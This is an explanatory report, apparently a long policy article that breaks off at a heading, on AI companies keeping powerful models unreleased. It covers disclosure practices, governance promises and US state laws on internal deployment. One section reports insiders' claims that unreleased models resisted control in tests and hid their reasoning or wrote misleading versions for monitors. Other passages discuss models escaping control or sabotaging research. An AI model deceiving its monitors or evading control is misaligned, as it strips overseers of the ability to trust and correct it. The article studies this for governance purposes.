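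An AI company can lose its lead within weeks. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while only selected users had access to the model. By November 13, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it, PYMNTS reports.

### Results from models that outsiders cannot use

Companies also publicise the achievements of models that they have not released. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026, companies announced results on problems that mathematicians had not solved. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed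 in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. It has far-reaching consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to prove the full hypothesis.

A little over three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge published millions of lines of code that a computer can use to check the proof. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and he had not yet written a conventional paper about it. Mills reports that Alpöge, too, used an unreleased research version of Claude.

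OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale on October 6, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

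Mathematical proofs are an unusually good way to advertise a model without sharing it. Anyone with the expertise, or a proof-checking program, can verify a proof without access to the model that wrote it. This reduces the problem Arrow described, because investors and recruits can see that the company has something valuable without being given it. Rivals learn what the model can do, but little about how to build one like it. These announcements count against the prediction by Stix and colleagues that companies might keep their progress secret to make the race less intense, at least for abilities that make a company look good. A company that announces a proof can still withhold how well the same model designs AI experiments.

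Researchers also want credit. Alpöge called the timing of his announcement "horrible" but said that he "could not live if I waited even longer", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). He had evidently already held the result back for some time. A company that wanted to hide such a model for years would have to persuade researchers like him not to publish their most important work.

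### Open about abilities, closed about methods

Companies generally tell the public much more about what a model can do than about how they made it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's exam results in detail but left out its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages but describes the training data only as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

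*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured this pattern across the industry by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each disclosed for its main model. Of these questions, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and chips, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the scores, and their corrections raised the average by almost ten points.

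The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, with scores between 26 and 46. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored at most three of the 34 points for how they built their models, and neither earned any of the nine points for computing power.

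One of those nine questions is about how a company divides its chips among the teams that build and release its model. More detailed figures on chip use, including chips used for customers and for unreleased models, would help outsiders judge whether a company was holding a model back to speed up its own research.

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, so Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a choice. But IBM put the model's total cost at about $10 million, and a company that makes small, cheap models has fewer secrets that a leading laboratory would want. Its openness does not show that OpenAI could be as open without hurting its competitive position. Developers may also keep their training data secret more because of lawsuits than because of rivals. Several face copyright suits, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

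The Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, but these figures overstate the decline. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that the criteria changed in 2025. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Four companies also entered the Index for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. The nine companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both 2024 and 2025 averaged about 49 in 2025.

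Even so, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic was among those that prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Hidden reasoning and rules against copying

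Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is valuable to rivals because a model learns more from training on worked solutions than on answers alone. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. One reason it gave was competitive advantage. It also said that it wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of bad behaviour, which would work less well if it had to train the model to keep that text presentable for customers.

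The Chinese company DeepSeek showed the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone train other models on that reasoning. Google at first showed the reasoning of its Gemini models, then replaced it with summaries later that year. Wan and colleagues give one of their 100 points for access to a model's reasoning text, and their scores imply that Anthropic received that point for Claude 4.

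Companies also restrict copying by contract. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid them to use its service to train competing models. Such terms let a company sell to almost everyone while prohibiting the use that would shorten its lead. But they bind only people who have agreed to them, and breaches are hard to detect.

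The companies complain that this is not enough. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, the month Mythos Preview went into internal use, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in stricter controls on Chinese competitors. Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if the accusation is true, the small gap between that model and the best closed models is weaker evidence that followers can keep up without copying.

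Anthropic responded to the copying it alleged by blocking accounts and improving detection. It kept selling its models, and four months after making the accusation it put its most capable public model yet on general sale. Fear of distillation has so far led companies to hide their models' reasoning and write restrictive terms, but there is little sign that it has kept a whole model off the market for long.

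### Which motives fit the delays

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits a safety motive best. The company had planned a release, cancelled it at short notice and gave an embarrassing explanation. If it had only wanted to keep a good model to itself, it could have said it needed more time. Anthropic has also told Mills that it delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Delaying training is stronger evidence of a safety motive than delaying release, because the company has no model to use in private while it waits.

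Competition explains much of the secrecy about methods, as OpenAI has said of both GPT-4 and o1. Delayed releases that only competition can explain are harder to find. The timing of the first Claude's release comes closest, because Anthropic waited until others had caught up, but the company had few customers at the time, and by waiting it lost the chance to win many more.

The evidence about Anthropic's motives for limiting access to Mythos Preview is mixed. Anthropic gave defenders access, as a company worried about misuse would. It also said in advance that it aimed to widen access, and nine weeks later it released Fable 5 with safeguards against the danger it had described. The organisations with access to the preview included Google and Microsoft, which a company mainly afraid of its rivals would be unlikely to invite. However, their use was limited to cybersecurity, and OpenAI was not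 a founding member.

Anthropic's own use of the model is less consistent with a fear of misuse. Its staff came to use Mythos Preview broadly, often giving it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to its report that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company may have been more careful than its policy required, or it may have had other reasons for withholding it as well.

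Anthropic could afford the delay. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, although it kept its best model from most customers for all but the last three weeks, as we would expect from the argument about selling the previous model. Whatever its reason for the delay, the company also gained something from it, because its staff had a model of this class for 15 weeks before the public did. If the model had made Anthropic's research 1.5 times as fast, and no rival had anything similar, its lead would have grown by seven or eight weeks. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of doubling the pace of progress, though it was less sure of this than for any earlier model.

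A shortage of computing power may also have contributed. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists partner prices of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 and $50, 60% less. The preview may therefore have been too expensive to run for a mass market. But a company short of chips can raise its price until demand falls to what it can serve, so a shortage explains a high price better than it explains a refusal to sell.

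Outsiders cannot tell why Gemini 4 Carbon and the two companies' mathematical models were held back. Each may have needed too many chips for general use, needed more safety testing, or been more valuable to its owner as a research tool. Government orders also complicate the dates, because they can cause delays that a company did not choose. The United States made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days in June 2026.

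### Models that would be missing from the record

The public record contains only models that somebody announced or leaked. A model that a company had successfully hidden would not be in the table, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that none exists. The Transparency Index has the same problem because Wan and colleagues left out developers that had not released a model in 2025, such as Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing until it reaches its goal.

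Recent delays between a model's existence and its announcement look short partly because the longer ones have not ended yet. The delay appears to have shrunk from about 15 months for Voice Engine and seven for GPT-4 to six weeks for Mythos Preview, well below Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. But nobody outside OpenAI could have included Voice Engine in this comparison before March 2024. If a company began using a model in January 2026 and hid it for 15 months, the public would not hear of it until the spring of 2027.

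Companies also choose which facts to reveal about the models they do announce. They have published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and reported a model's skill at breaking into computers, which must have been uncomfortable to disclose. They have published much less about how they use their best models themselves. Stix and colleagues note that companies could use internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, and that no public evidence shows whether they do.

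The record puts some limits on what a company could be hiding. The existence of Mythos Preview leaked within about a month of its wide internal use, even though the company had strong reasons to protect it. A much larger secret would involve more chips and probably more people, although AI that does more of the research would reduce the number who need to know. Outsiders can learn more from employees' accounts and from laws that make companies report on unreleased models. Without these, they can more confidently rule out a secret that hundreds of people have kept for years than a recent one kept by a few dozen.

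## What insiders and company documents say

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models far more powerful than any on sale. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

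Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models to themselves and give customers only products built on them, for uses such as business, science and mathematics. A company that did this would be the only user of its models and the only supplier of products built on them, whether its motive was safety or profit.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Recent events support Anthropic's first point. Unreleased models caused some of the year's worst incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

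Neither company has published the test results behind these accounts, so outsiders cannot judge how powerful or dangerous the models are. The sources were unnamed, few, and probably unrepresentative. Their warnings are more credible because many employees own shares, which would lose value if investors believed the company could not sell its best work. Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market only five days earlier. However, employees who call their own product "too powerful to release" are also praising it, and those who are losing an argument at work may hope that publicity will help them.

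Some insiders have said similar things under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. But Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own, though it will let outside evaluators work inside it.

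### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Private documents can be better evidence of motive than public statements. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company. He sued OpenAI in 2024, and both sides published emails from its early years. Each side chose emails that helped its case, so the published record is incomplete.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. OpenAI therefore began partly out of fear that another company would monopolise the technology. The founders announced it that December as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said everyone should benefit from the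 results, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

The founders had thus privately agreed to start open and close later, a year before Bostrom analysed that policy. Sutskever wanted to close later because he feared that an unscrupulous group with enough computers could use published research to build something dangerous. OpenAI released this email to show that Musk had known about the plan, but it also shows that the public's impression of OpenAI's intentions differed from the founders' own.

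OpenAI's founders shared a goal and knew each other well, but they did not trust any one founder with sole control. By 2017 they knew they would need billions of dollars, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected in an email that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they did not want to depend on his word. They pointed out that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the same email they asked Altman why he cared so much about becoming chief executive.

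The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Altman testified that the founders had not thought any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). This suited the defence, which argued that Musk had left after the others refused to let him control the for-profit company. A November 2017 entry in Brockman's private journal is harder to dismiss as advocacy. In it, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a non-profit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

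A nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether the founders had broken a promise, or whether their early messages had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use assets for a stated public purpose. The case forced people to answer questions under oath, but the public did not see Brockman's journal until more than eight years after he wrote it. A lead in AI is likely to last months, so evidence from a lawsuit like this would mostly come out too late to affect how a company used its lead.

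### What employees could say and what directors were told

OpenAI gave former employees a strong reason not to speak sooner. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. The agreement went further than protecting trade secrets, because it would have barred him from calling the company reckless even if he revealed nothing about how its models worked.

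Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them. Former employees may therefore have made less public criticism before 2024 than they would have liked.

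In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that the companies knew far more about their systems' abilities and risks than they were required to disclose, and that employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. Existing whistleblower protections mostly covered illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

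The letter's signatories asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks and to tolerate open criticism by staff. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Where no adequate channel existed, they said, companies should not punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks, though employees should still avoid revealing trade secrets unnecessarily. The letter could not bind any company, but some of its requests have since become law.

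Even a company's directors may not be told what it is doing, though they can demand information and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

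According to reporting by Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022, before GPT-4 was on sale, that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to the model. Toner asked for the evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval, and the independent directors found out when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway.

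Toner lost her board seat in the dispute, so she has an interest in justifying Altman's dismissal. ChatGPT ran on an older model and OpenAI expected little from it, which might explain why nobody told the board in advance. A law firm concluded that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, but OpenAI hired the firm after the board had changed and Altman had returned.

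Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes this to a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Employees had been about to sell shares at a high price, so they stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. The directors had the formal power to hold Altman to account, but they lacked the information to use it well and the support to make their decision last.

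### Promises to limit a monopoly

Companies have also made promises that could stop them from keeping advanced AI to themselves, or at least limit what they gain from it.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Does it cover unreleased models? | Has it changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Mainly OpenAI's own directors | Yes, in general terms | Its wording survived the 2025 restructuring |
| OpenAI's profit cap | The non-profit's board and state attorneys general | Only through the profits they earn | Abolished in 2025 |
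| OpenAI's agreements with two states | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Partly; a committee can halt releases | In force since October 2025 |
| AGI terms with Microsoft | The two companies | Yes, under the 2025 version | Rewritten in 2025, removed in 2026 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect | Only through the board | Voting rules rewritten for the 2026 stock-market listing |
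| Safe Superintelligence's plan | Its founders | Yes, all of them | Possibly abandoned in 2026 |

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and would work out the details case by case. It has not stopped competing with Anthropic, whose models were level with its own in October 2026.

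The clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping a rival could work only if OpenAI knew how far ahead the rival was, so a first developer that concealed its progress would get no help. If the clause did work, removing a competitor would make the race less dangerous but also bring the world closer to having a single project. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but it does not promise to sell AGI or to publish how it works. It predicted there that it would publish less over time for safety and security reasons.

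When OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if their share of the profits came to $5 billion, the non-profit would get the other $4 billion. The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become an extraordinarily profitable monopoly. It would not have stopped the company from keeping AGI for its own use, but it reduced what investors would gain if it did.

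In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped shares with ordinary ones. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Under the old arrangement it would have received every dollar above the caps, whereas now it gets roughly a quarter of every dollar from the first. This is better for the foundation if the company does moderately well and much worse if the company comes to dominate the economy.

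The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained several commitments before they allowed OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model, but halting a release would not by itself stop OpenAI from keeping the model for its own use. The agreements could also change. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify them, should its structure lower the price it could get in a stock-market listing.

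### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI gave it a licence to use OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The exclusion was meant to keep a commercial partner from owning AGI, but a clause like this also gives each side a financial reason to argue about what counts as AGI.

If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it until it reached AGI, announcing AGI would save it $10 billion a year. OpenAI would therefore want a looser definition of AGI than Microsoft would. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI would have found it hard to meet that definition with a system it had never sold. It might also have preferred to say nothing and keep paying, because an announcement would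 alert governments and competitors.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but would lose its rights to research when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Research included models meant only for internal use. OpenAI could therefore have gained sole access to those models before the end of 2030, but only by showing outsiders its evidence of AGI.

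The same agreement lifted a restriction that had barred Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The original contract had also prevented Microsoft from owning AGI.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, but two months later both were gone (Willison, 2026). Only the two companies could have objected to the change. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI no longer saves money by declaring AGI, but it also no longer has a reason to let a panel examine its most advanced system. The full contract is private, so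 outsiders cannot tell how it now applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has given a group of outsiders, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect four of its seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees choose their own successors. According to Anthropic's listing prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors.

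The trust has not always had a board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the four directors chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Even with a full board, the trustees have little direct control over unreleased models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management and strategy. Before the listing, Anthropic had to tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. Keeping a model for internal use is not a transfer, so this rule would not warn the trustees about it. They would have to hear about it from the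 directors, two of whom sit on a safety and risk committee, and could then replace directors who failed to act.

Others can overrule the trust. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch complained that shareholders could apparently change or abolish it and that Anthropic had not published the details. The lawyers who designed the trust defended this power as a safeguard for shareholders in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and said that the required majority would grow over time. Mowshowitz reads the new prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This arrangement makes it harder for outside investors to force the company to release a dangerous model, but it offers much less protection if the founders and employees want to keep a powerful model to themselves.

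Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh both profits and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty, not other people the company affects, and the shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, who wrote in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, left the company in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing before it reached its goal. For two years the company published no research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), and its website offered little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Investors still valued it at $32 billion in 2025. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that it had raised $7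 billion by August 2026. This shows that a company can finance at least two years of near-total secrecy, but $7 billion is less than half of what Anthropic spent on its operations in the third quarter alone.

By November 2025, Sutskever had begun to qualify the plan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was valuable for people to see powerful AI in use, and that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve a gradual release. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said that Safe Superintelligence planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at a firm that had invested in the company, then announced that he had access to an important new model, but did not say whose it was. If it was Safe Superintelligence's, an investor had access to the model before the public knew what it could do.

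Unlike the other promises, the plan commits the company to withholding its models. The founders could abandon it because they had only announced it, and no customer or regulator had a right to hold them to it. The company's founding statement does not explain who would be allowed to use a superintelligence, or who would decide.

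## What the law requires a company to reveal about an unreleased model

Suppose a company with billions of dollars in sales finishes training a model today, December 5, 2026, finds it far stronger than anything on the market, and gives it only to its own staff. None of the new American laws on advanced AI would require the company to announce the model publicly. California would require a confidential summary of any assessment the company had made of catastrophic risks from using the model, but the next summary might not be due for three months. New York and Illinois will have similar rules from January 1, 2027. Lawyers disagree about how far the European Union's rules apply.

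A law can require a report when a company trains a model, uses it, releases it or has an accident with it. Current laws require the most detailed public reports only when a company releases a model, so a company that never does so doesn't have to write them.

### Why release is a late trigger

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a product just before release makes much less sense for AI than for cars or toys. The customer bears most of the danger from a car or a toy, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Thieves may copy it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals of its own and sabotage the company's research. A test shortly before release does nothing about these dangers if staff have already used the model for months.

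Training a model is also harder to undo than releasing it. A company can shut down a public service, but thieves can steal a model's weights even when nobody is using them. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before using it widely inside the company, if not sooner. It also wanted them to publish their policies for models that outsiders cannot use, partly because such models might give a company immense power and the public should have time to prepare. METR accepted that secrecy offers some protection against theft, so it did not ask companies to announce every new ability immediately.

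Some laws might already have covered companies' internal use of their models. In early 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. But courts need not adopt the broadest reading, and California, New York and Illinois have since ruled it out by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party. All three states impose separate duties for internal use.

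### What the three states require

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a developer that, together with companies under common control, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a large enough model, but it does not have to tell anyone that training has begun. When it releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, and if it is a large developer, the report must also cover the model's risks. Giving the model to a dozen selected customers counts as a release, but lending it to outside testers does not.

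A large developer must also publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The framework covers procedures, so it need not reveal that a particular model exists. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public has no right to see these summaries, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know.

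Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so if foreign spies stole a company's model, the company might have nothing to report under this requirement. The provision most relevant to a secret model requires a company to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The insiders who told Axios that unreleased models had misled the people monitoring them were describing internal tests, so their companies might not have had to report the deception.

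SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may stay silent about its new model, but it may not tell the public that none of its models is dangerous when it has good reason to think that one is.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law closely but gives the state somewhat more control. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours and need the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for summaries. The state may share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's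 text expressly allows this only for incident reports and employees' reports. New York can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so officials could later ask for more detail about internal models without a new law.

Large developers must register with New York's Department of Financial Services and name their main owners and contacts, but they do not have to list their models. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced a special enforcement unit on November 17.

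Illinois requires an annual audit by a third party, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its law, SB 315, as the first in any state to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and whatever else the audit reasonably requires, though the company may insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises and take no copies. The company pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

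Illinois also requires quarterly summaries of internal risk, and the audit covers this duty. An auditor could therefore compare what the company told the state with the company's own records, which nobody outside the company can do under the California and New York laws. But the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law, not whether it should have such a model or keep it to itself. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that audits do not begin until January 2028, so a model that staff started using today could go more than a year without one.

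The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York has the same limits as Illinois. The original version of New York's law allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A public lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine, especially if the lawsuit revealed the model.

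### What a company could leave out

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined the California, New York and EU rules and a federal bill. They found that boundaries are unclear, that reports cannot keep up with constantly changing models, and that regulators depend on companies to tell them what exists.

California and New York require companies to describe how they review risks before they use a model extensively inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The threshold might depend on how many employees use the model, how long they have used it or how much the company relies on its work. A company could call the first months an experiment, and a model can move from experiment to daily use without a clear moment of decision.

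Three months is also a long time in AI research. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. Kwon and Casper note that each change could seem too small to report even if the changes together produced a very different model. On one measure of research ability, leading models have recently doubled their efficiency every three months, so a summary could describe a model half as efficient as the one in use when the next summary arrives. Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely inside the company for six weeks before announcing it, and a delay of that length could begin and end between two summaries.

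Officials receive the company's summary without the test results behind it. They have no independent way to check it and may not know if the summary leaves out a model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill would also ban deploying a model that has not met its requirements, but this would not affect a model that never left the company.

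The definition of catastrophic risk leaves an even larger gap for anyone worried about monopoly. All three state laws limit it to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. A model that did none of these things would not count as a catastrophic risk, even if it let its owner outtrade every bank or win every election. The laws expressly exclude losses in the value of shares, so a company would have nothing to report about a model whose only harm was to ruin its competitors.

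The revenue threshold can exempt a company that keeps its models to itself. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing, would not be a large developer unless a related company had enough revenue. It would still have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risk, and it would not face the penalties in California's law, which apply only to large developers. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, which could have covered such a company, but the amendment replaced this test with revenue. An established company could also eventually become exempt if it stopped selling its models. If Anthropic did so at the end of 2026, it would remain a large developer throughout 2027 and could cease to be one in 2028.

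New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company can hardly sell a model across America while avoiding New York, but it could keep an internal model on computers elsewhere and let only staff in other states use it. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, would be harder to avoid.

The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names New York's and California's as possible targets. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The federal government's 2026 testing framework is voluntary and covers models that a company is about to release.

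### The European argument

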